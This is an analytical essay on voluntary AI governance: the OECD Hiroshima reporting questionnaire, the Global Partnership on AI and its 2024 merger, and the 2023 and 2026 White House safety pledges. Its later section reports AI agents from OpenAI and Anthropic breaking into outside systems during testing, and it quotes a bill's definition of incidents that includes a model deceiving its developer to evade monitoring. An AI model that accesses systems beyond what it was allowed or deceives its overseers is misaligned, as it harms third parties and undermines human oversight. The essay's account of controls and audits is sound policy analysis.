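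The code is soft law. Governments drafted and endorsed it, and companies may follow it without signing anything. According to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, the companies behind the Seoul commitments had not explicitly endorsed the code by late 2024. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes a provision that also lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way.

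The G7's code is hard to monitor because it has no signatories. In March 2024 the G7's ministers promised a monitoring mechanism and asked the OECD to develop it. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Reporting* (2024) describes the task as monitoring the code's voluntary application "by organisations choosing to implement it". The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025 at the Paris AI summit.

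This stage was fully multistakeholder, though most of the participants were companies. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that helped to shape the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) questionnaire. Fourteen are companies or parts of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other three are the German research centre DFKI, the French testing laboratory LNE and the French non-profit SaferAI.

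### The questionnaire and its readers

The 2025 form had 39 questions under seven headings:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. publishing information about AI systems
4. internal governance and handling of incidents
5. marking AI-generated content
6. research on safety
7. benefits to society

It set no page limit and let each organisation decide whether to describe a single model or the whole company. Any organisation that developed or deployed advanced AI could answer if it was based in an OECD country, a country that adheres to the Recommendation, or a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which had joined forces with the OECD in July 2024. China is in none of these groups, which is enough to explain why no Chinese developer has reported.

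The OECD publishes every answer in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it, but states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions. It also states that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) added that neither the code nor the questionnaire rests on binding law. The OECD would therefore have no procedure for finding out whether a company had exaggerated its testing, and would impose no penalty if it had.

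It is less clear who reads the reports. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, usually the people who had written the answers. Some wrote for the OECD and the G7, to show that their company followed international norms. Others wrote for regulators, business customers or the general public. Many also saw a benefit inside the company, because preparing the answers made departments work together and clarify who was responsible for what.

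Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) surveyed 110 people in the AI field for *The HAIP Reporting Framework* and found that about half knew of the scheme but not in detail. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness in the wider industry is probably lower.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the form. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so that readers can count how many organisations report a practice. The form also distinguishes model developers from those who build applications on the models or only use them, and it includes questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

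### Who has reported

The first round produced 19 reports by the start of May 2025, and the total reached 25 by the end of the year. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026, and four more appeared by 19 November.

| Round | Reports | Leading Western developers that reported | Leading Western developers that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 25 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Meta, Mistral, xAI |
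| 2026, to 19 November | 35 | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google | Amazon, Meta, Mistral, xAI |

The growth is less impressive than it looks from the totals. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again by 19 November 2026, although the OECD asks for annual updates. Ten of the 35 reports in 2026 came from France, up from none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and promoted the new version, so its government may have recruited many of these organisations. The French newcomers included a legal-research company, a freelancing platform and RATP, the Paris transport operator. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea reported in both years. Such organisations may well learn from reporting, but their reports contain little about the risks of frontier models.

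When it launched the second version, OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it, but only about 20 had done so by 19 November. Amazon and Mistral were among those that had not. Both could still be included in the OECD's next analysis, because the OECD had extended the deadline for reports from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

Meta's absence is more telling, because Meta helped shape the form and then did not use it in either round. Mistral did not use it either. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had advised on the questionnaire reported in the first round. The others may still have had safety practices, since, as Wang and colleagues pointed out about the White House pledges, a company can do what it promised without publishing any evidence. But their failure to report shows that taking part in the forum did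 not oblige them to use what it produced.

### What the reports contain

After the first round, the OECD (2025) said in a press release that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The analysis behind it, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered 20 reports in which developers described their own practices. These reports are evidence that developers say they are taking such steps, but they cannot establish whether the systems became more secure.

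According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, developers of highly capable models described thresholds at which they add safeguards. Larger firms were testing watermarks and similar tools for marking AI-generated content, but adoption was limited. Companies worked with universities and governments more than with civil society.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports and were more critical. They found most answers, even the relatively detailed ones, "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations described tests in which staff attack their own model to find weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or results. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. This was partly due to the form, because many of its questions were about whether an organisation did something, not how.

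The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen covered a whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Bogen and colleagues list lengths from 9 to 60 pages. Microsoft's report was the longest, while OpenAI's had 30 pages and Anthropic's had 10. Length was a poor guide to substance. TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, submitted 43 pages although it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI.

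Bogen and colleagues concluded that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail in their reports than smaller ones, even though they have more staff to write the answers. Some developers of the underlying models were vague about how their policies worked in practice and relied on links to documents they had already published, which they can change at any time. The researchers' institution, Brookings, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one member of the team has since joined Amazon. These ties would more likely have softened the criticism, so they are no reason to discount it.

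The second version of the form makes it possible to count some answers, which the first did not. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy AI agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments that covered the whole system around the model, including the tools, data and other software an agent can reach. A regulator could learn from this that wider assessment is feasible, since one very small company reported doing it, and that most organisations had not described it.

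### Do voluntary reports prepare the way for regulation?

Defenders of the scheme can point to climate reporting. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Unmitigated?* that companies at first described their emissions and climate risks inconsistently. A task force published a common format in 2017, researchers used it to compare companies, and standard-setters later built it into mandatory rules. *Unmitigated?* places AI risk reporting at the start of the same path. On this view, the quality of the early reports matters less than the habit of reporting and a shared set of questions that legislators can adopt.

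The change in conduct that Saeri and colleagues cite came after reporting became compulsory. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to disclose emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. This comparison measures the effect of the mandate, so it can't show that the earlier years of voluntary reporting were necessary or even helpful.

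In Europe, voluntary reporting on AI has come to rely partly on the law. The French safety organisation CeSIA compared the second version of the questionnaire with the EU AI Act and its code of practice. It found that 80% of the questions concerned matters the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, showed strong or partial alignment. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA's Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter welcome this because companies can reuse the evidence they prepare for the EU. This does save work, but companies that do it are republishing evidence they produced because of the law. Hersey (2025) reported in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that even in the first round, developers emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

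The objection that self-description takes little effort is strong. Writing a report takes staff time, but no more for a careless company than for a careful one, so readers can infer little about a company's care from the fact that it wrote one. Some of the staff Ema and colleagues interviewed had mainly reorganised information that was already public. A false statement might expose an American company to a deception claim, as lawyers have argued about the White House pledges, but that risk also gives companies a reason to keep their answers vague.

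Companies also choose which risks to discuss. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Several of the risks that experts considered most severe were mentioned by almost no company. Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which risks they face and how they address each one, so that outsiders can see what is missing.

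The companies that report have resisted closer comparison. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. They argued that simple scores would discourage companies from volunteering information, and the researchers largely agreed. This is a fair concern in a voluntary scheme, since a company that fears a low score can decline to report, as Meta has done even without scoring. But if companies will report only on condition that nobody ranks them, the reports cannot become fully comparable until a government makes them compulsory.

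The reporting framework is therefore a plausible draft of a future disclosure law but weak evidence of how safely any developer behaves. Governments could make it more valuable without passing a new law. Bogen and colleagues suggest that supporters of the Hiroshima process consider how a good report could count in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. They also want each organisation to state which parts of its report an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what they found.

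## The Global Partnership on AI: from new institution to OECD programme

France and Canada planned the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) as a standing source of expert advice to governments, and had hoped to lead it. The United States joined only after it was satisfied that GPAI would not make policy. The OECD now uses the GPAI name for its AI work.

### How the United States came to join

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and France in 2019. Their joint statement of June 2018 started the project, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The project was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and was first called the International Panel on AI. France spoke of "a long-term role in proposing guidelines" for AI, according to *A new institution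 for governing AI* (2024), a history of the organisation by the American think tank Brookings.

At the G7 summit in Biarritz in 2019, every member except the United States supported the panel, but the leaders' text was much more cautious. They promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", share research and bring international initiatives together. A promise to explore is easy to keep, and the G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) gave Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom full marks for doing so.

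The Trump administration objected that too much focus on regulation would hold back American innovation. It changed its mind in May 2020, partly because of China. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance. He also said that the partnership's scope had changed during a year of negotiations, and that the Americans had pressed for clarity that it would not be "a standard-setting or policy-making body" (*US Joins International AI Panel*, Manufacturing Business Technology).

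According to Brookings, the Americans also wanted a new name because they disliked the association with the IPCC and climate change. They supported placing the secretariat at the OECD, which President Macron had already announced in October 2019, and suggested the OECD's AI principles as the foundation.

G7 technology ministers agreed to launch GPAI on 28 May 2020. On 15 June, fourteen countries and the European Union published the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The fourteen were the G7 countries plus Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea.

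### Who could decide what

Only countries and the EU could be members of GPAI. Company employees took part as individual experts, alongside academics, trade unionists and campaigners, and did not represent their employers. A Google or Microsoft employee could therefore help write a GPAI report without committing the company to anything in it.

GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) gave the final say to a Council of member governments. Ministers met once a year to admit new members and approve themes. Officials met three times a year to appoint experts, approve projects and set the budget. If a member objected to a proposal, the Council could still pass it by a two-thirds majority.

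The Steering Committee, which sat below the Council, had six seats for governments and six for experts, one of them for industry. It turned the experts' proposals into an annual work plan and sent it to the Council. It also decided by a two-thirds majority, so with all twelve seats filled, neither governments nor experts could pass anything without at least two votes from the other side. This gave outside experts more power than they usually have in an intergovernmental body, but the Council could reject whatever the committee proposed.

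Four expert working groups did the research, covering responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. CEIMIA, a centre in Montreal, supported the first two groups, and the French research institute Inria supported the other two from Paris. The centres organised meetings, ran the experts' elections and handled money for projects.

The experts could publish without the governments' approval. A project's leaders had to approve its report, and governments could comment on drafts, but the text remained the experts' "sole responsibility". Every publication needed a disclaimer identifying whose views it contained. Ministers could issue their own recommendations based on a report, but these would not have legally bound any government, because membership did "not entail any legally binding rights or obligations".

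Under the Terms of Reference, ministers could expel a member by a two-thirds vote if it failed to uphold the OECD's AI principles, and officials could exclude an expert who acted against those principles or had a conflict of interest. The terms had no equivalent sanction for companies because companies had never joined.

### What happened to three projects

In the social media project, GPAI's experts tried harder than in any other to turn a report into a change in company practice. They studied recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. Such a system learns from how people respond to posts it has already selected for them, so it may reinforce its existing predictions about a user and lead that person towards ever narrower content. The experts wanted to know whether this process moves people towards terrorist and violent extremist material.

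They concluded in 2021 that the best methods for finding out were available only inside the companies, and proposed that companies use those methods to answer questions of public interest. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) describes the year of negotiation that followed. The team talked to Twitter, an industry forum on terrorist content, and officials working on the Christchurch Call, an initiative in which governments and companies try to remove such content from the internet. In 2022 the United States and New Zealand announced a pilot with Twitter and Microsoft to test software from another organisation, OpenMined, that was meant to let outsiders study data while protecting users' privacy.

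Two governments and two companies agreed to try something close to what the experts had proposed. But they had only announced the pilot when the report was written, and news of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter arrived as it went to press. Nothing in GPAI's rules would have required a new owner to carry out the plan. Knott and colleagues also complained that companies mostly sent lawyers and policy staff to the talks, although the questions concerned technical systems that only their engineers fully understood.

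The second project also concerned privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing individual records. Singapore contributed C$1.5 million. CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025), which covers the period to March 2024, describes the work as the first multilateral collaboration to demonstrate such technologies. It lists the result as an "introductory technical demonstration". A demonstration can show that a method works, but an agency or company would still have to put it into regular use.

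For the third, the United Kingdom gave C$3.3 million for work on data justice (how fairly the collection and use of data treat people) and data trusts, which manage data on other people's behalf. The project produced tools for assessing and implementing data justice. The centre promoted it with 76 posts on LinkedIn and X, which drew about 24,000 impressions. The British funding is better evidence of interest than this publicity, but a government can pay for a tool without changing how its own departments handle data.

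CEIMIA counted 50 deliverables from 28 projects, including some of its own projects outside GPAI, and classed 34 of the deliverables as real-world and applied. Seed funding totalled a little over C$3.5 million, or about C$125,000 per project. With that much, a working group could write a good report or build a prototype, but would have needed a richer partner to get either into wide use.

### How well the Brookings diagnosis holds up

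Brookings blamed GPAI's troubles on its organisational structure, unstable budget and unclear mission. GPAI's own documents support most of this diagnosis but suggest that Brookings overstated parts of it.

Brookings argued that two countries in effect organised all the substantive work, which left the others with little sense of ownership. This is wrong on paper, because every member had a seat on the Council that approved projects and appointed experts, but it is more plausible in practice. In March 2024, almost four years after the launch, the centres in Montreal and Paris together still supported all four working groups, and a third centre, in Tokyo, was only being set up. Brookings also wrote that outsiders, including the OECD, had no clear way to contribute. That complaint may fit the earlier years better, because the revised rules of 2022 invited the OECD into each working group.

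The criticism of the budget is largely right. Members were expected to fund the secretariat through equal but voluntary contributions, set at €54,000 a year each just before the merger. If all 29 members had paid, the secretariat would have had about €1.6 million a year. Brookings estimated that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Canada and France paid for their own centres and projects raised money separately. Still, an organisation that depends on annual voluntary payments will struggle to keep staff, and Brookings reported frequent turnover.

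The Montreal centre obtained C$5.4 million from the United Kingdom and C$1.5 million from Singapore, so Brookings went too far in calling it "nearly impossible" for foreign governments to fund the Canadian and French centres. However, this money was for particular projects, and the centre could not rely on it for general running costs.

The opening pages of GPAI's rules show the confusion about its mission. In one paragraph, GPAI undertakes to assess the evidence on AI's impacts, and options for "adaptation and mitigation", in a way that is "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent". This wording is very close to the IPCC's mandate, and it remained in the text two years after the Americans had secured a different name for the body. Two paragraphs later, GPAI is to concentrate on applying AI and the OECD principles, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy".

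An expert who read the first passage could reasonably expect to advise governments on policy, and a government official could point to the second to disagree. Brookings reported that this confusion did arise, and that it frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". "Dearth" is a little harsh given the number of deliverables from Montreal, although that number doesn't measure how useful they were.

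### The merger of July 2024

The immediate cause of the merger was an expiring agreement between Canada, France and the OECD. The OECD hosted the secretariat under this agreement, which was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a replacement failed, and the members obtained a six-month extension. A group of 18 members then considered whether to keep the old structure with a secretariat somewhere else or form a joint partnership with the OECD. In March 2024 the Council chose the joint partnership.

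According to the concept note, GPAI (2024), officials approved the terms on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval. GPAI's rules normally allowed two weeks for comment, but the hosting arrangement expired on 30 June. The members announced the new partnership in New Delhi in July.

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 28 countries and the EU | 44 countries and the EU |
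| Decisions by governments | Two-thirds majority if a member objects | Consensus |
| Steering body | Six governments and six experts, with power to decide some matters | Governments, experts and stakeholder groups, with no power to decide |
| Reports under the GPAI name | Project leaders approve them | Governments approve them by consensus |
| How experts enter | Members nominate them, or they nominate themselves | Members nominate them, or the secretariat invites them |
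| Annual fee | €54,000 | €20,000, only for members that do not already pay into the OECD's core budget |

Membership rose because all OECD countries joined automatically. Six members came from outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. They have the same rights as the OECD countries, including an equal say on new members and the work programme. This matters especially for India, which helped found GPAI and would otherwise have taken part in an OECD committee without equal rights.

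Under the merger, the OECD's core funds now pay for most of the secretariat, and fees from the six member countries outside the OECD would add only €120,000 a year.

The merger gave GPAI's experts more access to policymakers but cost them some independence. GPAI had about 150 experts before the merger, and the combined community has more than 500. Their working groups can now bring a paper directly to the officials who write OECD recommendations, a policy role many of the experts had wanted. But they no longer hold half the votes on any decision-making committee. Business, civil society and trade unions attend the governments' meetings as observers, who may speak but not vote.

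Every government must also agree before a report can appear as a GPAI document, so a single member could now block a critical report that the old rules would have allowed to be published with a disclaimer. Experts may still publish outside the official programme under a related brand, after governments have had three weeks to comment, but GPAI will not fund the work.

Acceptance by all the governments gives an official report more weight, but it also makes the report less likely to include findings that one of them would not welcome.

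### Malta, Saudi Arabia and the current programme

Malta announced its accession on 13 February 2026, and a week later ministers at the GPAI Council in New Delhi welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* now lists 46 member countries and the EU, for a total of 47 members.

The entry of Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, departs from the original case for GPAI. The founders had appealed to "our shared democratic values", and Kratsios had presented the partnership as an answer to China's use of technology against civil liberties. A new member must adhere to the OECD's AI principles and show that it actively promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights". Existing members judge whether an applicant meets these conditions, and they decide by consensus, so no government, including the United States, blocked Saudi Arabia's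 application. Wider membership may help GPAI spread its tools, but Saudi Arabia's admission also shows that governments can interpret the entry conditions generously.

The ministers' summary, GPAI (2026), lists current work that includes a database of national AI policies, figures on computing capacity and investment, analysis of AI agents, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, a study of AI in agriculture and a policy toolkit for economies worldwide. GPAI is developing the toolkit with countries and organisations outside the partnership. It also plans to make the Hiroshima reporting questionnaire easier to use. Much of this work is useful to officials, but none of it places a duty on developers.

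It is also hard to tell what GPAI adds. The G7 gave the Hiroshima questionnaire to the OECD before the merger, and the OECD would presumably maintain its policy database with or without the GPAI name. The centres have a more separate identity. In November 2025 the Montreal centre released, as its own work, a report with roadmaps for making AI rules and technical systems compatible across borders (CEIMIA, 2025).

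### Is it fair to judge GPAI as a regulator?

GPAI's defenders can reasonably argue that it was never meant to bind anyone. Its rules limited it to applied work, a limit the United States had made a condition of joining. The lack of binding commitments was therefore a choice by governments rather than a failure by the experts.

A research body should still produce research that people use, and GPAI has a modest record of doing so. Brookings, which was sympathetic to the idea of GPAI, named the growth in membership as its "most demonstrable success". That is a diplomatic achievement, which is an odd leading success for an organisation whose purpose was practical projects.

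The social media study also shows why applied research and regulation are hard to separate. The experts needed internal access to companies, which no company was required to give. By the end of 2022 they were suggesting that an independent regulatory body coordinate future pilots.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give data to researchers who study systemic risks. It covers access to data, not studies run with a company's internal methods, and it has worked unevenly. The Global Disinformation Index (2026) reports that, of 46 applications in one register, platforms or regulators had decided 34 and accepted 20. The most common reason for rejection was that the research did not address systemic risks. The organisation thinks this allows platforms to define the term for themselves. Even so, those 20 research teams could make a legal claim, while GPAI's experts had to rely on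 an invitation.

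## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

GPAI never asked companies to promise anything, but the White House has done so several times, and two of the resulting agreements cover AI safety in general. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven AI developers, and nine more companies signed over the following year. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page agreement that he called "morally binding". Both agreements were between government and industry, and no university, trade union or campaign group signed either.

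### Eight promises, three rounds of signing

On 21 July 2023 the White House brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI together to reach a consensus on responsible AI, according to COSSA's *White House Secures Commitments from Leading AI Companies for Safer AI Development*, a notice from an American social science association. The administration was also consulting allied governments at the time. As Wang and colleagues set them out, the companies made these commitments:

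1. Attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), using both staff and outsiders, and look for risks that include biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and the control of systems by autonomous AI.
2. Share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model.
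4. Reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images.
6. Report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and on suitable and unsuitable uses.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The last of these is hardly a safety promise. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists cancer prevention and climate change as examples, so a company that sells AI to hospitals or energy firms could keep the promise through its ordinary business.

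Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023. Apple followed in July 2024, after announcing Apple Intelligence.

The White House changed the scope of the promises between the first two rounds. In July they applied to generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. In September they applied to models more powerful than the signing company's best model to date.

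This mattered most for companies behind the frontier. Suppose a company's next model was better than its previous ones but still weaker than GPT-4. The July wording would not have covered that model, so the company could have signed without taking on any obligation. The September wording covered it. Neither version covered models already on the market, a limit that the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out in the week after the first signing.

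The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect. The administration was preparing an executive order and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety praised the seven companies for accepting more oversight while remaining competitive, and hoped the pledges would "set the stage" for something binding.

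A binding measure was supposed to follow the 2023 pledges, and in October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that Wang and colleagues class among the mandatory measures of the period. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The pledges remained in place, but without the binding measure.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The fullest assessment of the 2023 pledges came out in August 2025. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on their 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that companies would control their own scores by deciding what to disclose.

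The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%, equivalent to four. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%. At least one company got full marks on six of the eight commitments, and at least one got zero on five.

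Companies scored worst by far on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. The team looked for evidence of cybersecurity around the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero; the other eleven companies included Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Apple.

Some of those zeros have fairly innocent explanations. A company may keep its defences secret because publishing them would help an attacker. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend different commitments for different kinds of company, but they still think most companies could have disclosed more without harming their security or profits.

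The indicator on child protection shows what the scores can establish. In the commitment on risks to society, companies promise, among other things, to work on "protecting children". The team turned this phrase into an indicator of whether a company takes steps to protect children. They gathered the company's main policies, technical reports and blog posts. They then asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might count, and read the documents it linked to. If they found enough evidence, they gave the company a 1, and otherwise a 0.

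A company could earn the point for a March 2023 policy that banned using a chatbot to sexualise children, even though it would have written the policy four months before the White House announced any pledges. A rival that had a large child-safety team but published nothing about its work would get a 0. Since the indicator is yes-or-no, a company that expanded a small programme tenfold after signing would score the same as one that left its programme unchanged.

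So the scores measure disclosure, which is a reasonable guide to conduct only where companies have reason to publicise what they do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, so a 0 does not prove a broken promise.

The scores are even weaker evidence of additionality. The team scored only signatories, at a single point in time. To estimate additionality, it would also have needed data on each company's practices before July 2023 and a comparison with developers that had not signed, such as xAI. The results are best read as a record of what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, before most of the models now in use existed.

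### The Hugging Face incident and the pressure to act

Companies could score high for disclosure and still have accidents. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

The incident with the greatest political effect was a hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers to share. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the hack "ignited the latest safety push". It also led to a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI. A week before the White House meeting, OpenAI revealed that another of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during testing, according to Euronews' *Top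 AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026).

The Australian case exposes a gap in the 2023 pledges, which focused on making products safe before public release. The agent caused damage during the pre-release testing meant to make it safe.

OpenAI had pledged three years earlier to red-team for cyber capabilities, so it had not simply overlooked the danger. On the day of the White House meeting, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Duball adds that, according to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If that account is right, staff had no way to make executives act on a warning, and a promise to run tests does not solve that problem.

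By then the administration had political reasons to produce something quickly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Midterm elections were due on 3 November. Several AI executives had also called for a slower pace, most prominently Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

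### The Joint Commitment of 29 September 2026

President Trump hosted the executives at a closed lunch on 29 September and published the agreement the same day on Truth Social, his social media platform. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump posted it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The document makes no special provision for machines that surpass humans.

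Six company leaders signed alongside the president: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. All of their companies except xAI had also signed in 2023. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple had signed the earlier commitments but did not sign the 2026 pledge.

The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company is to:

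1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as they should, during both training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
2. empower an internal team to ensure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
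3. engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended"
4. appoint an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes what they find.

This design addresses the problem in the OpenAI story fairly well. An engineer whose managers ignored a warning could take it to the internal team, the auditor might find the problem independently, and directors outside management would hear about it. The controls also apply during training, so the promise covers at least some of the period before release.

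The weak point is the phrase "as intended", because each company decides what its controls are for, and the auditor then assesses whether they do that. A developer could, for example, set an alarm to go off when an agent contacts more than 1,000 outside computers in an hour. If the agent contacted 40 and broke into one of them, the alarm would stay silent, and an auditor could truthfully report that it was operating as intended. A stricter text would have required the auditor to assess whether the controls were good enough. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues more broadly that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

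The word "independent" has a similar problem, because the company chooses the auditor and the four layers do not limit how much it may pay the auditor or what other work it may give them. Nor do the layers specify what the company must let the auditor see. They also set no deadlines and no level of risk at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. The Seoul promises of 2024 at least required each company to define such a level for itself.

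The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes them as accepting that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They said they were committed to the controls whether or not the law required them.

Trump compared the document to a constitution and told reporters it was "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Under the definitions used here, it is a voluntary commitment. It could still have some moral force, because a chief executive who personally signed it in front of the president would be embarrassed if the public learned he had broken it. The public might not find out, though, since the audit reports go to the board and the four layers do not require a company to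 publish them or name its auditor.

### Incident reporting, model reviews and Congress

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. By 16 October, a new administration body, the Super Intelligence Force, had held its first meeting. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the force commissioned a study of AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also assigned Emil Michael, who joined the administration in 2025 to run the Pentagon's research and engineering, to set up ways to report incidents.

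Incident reporting could supply much of what the accord lacks. If companies had to tell the government each time an agent broke into an outside system, officials would have evidence of whether the controls worked and would not need to rely on what companies say they intend to do. The value of such reporting would depend largely on who must report, how soon, and whether the public can see the reports. An optional scheme would probably have the same weakness as the OECD questionnaire, which companies can leave blank if their answers would make them look bad.

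It would also need a definition of an incident. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), a congressional bill text from July, contains a possible one. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. An agent that hacked another company against its developer's wishes would arguably count as a loss of control. This definition is far more precise than anything in the accord, and such precision would stop a company from describing a break-in as an ordinary software bug.

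The prospects for a federal law looked poor when the companies signed. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for legislation that Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had made the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Trump did ask Congress for one AI law that day, which would write the term "Super Intelligence" into statute (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

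The administration can also examine models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre evaluate new systems before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. The centre looks for cybersecurity and other national security risks, but officials do not block releases.

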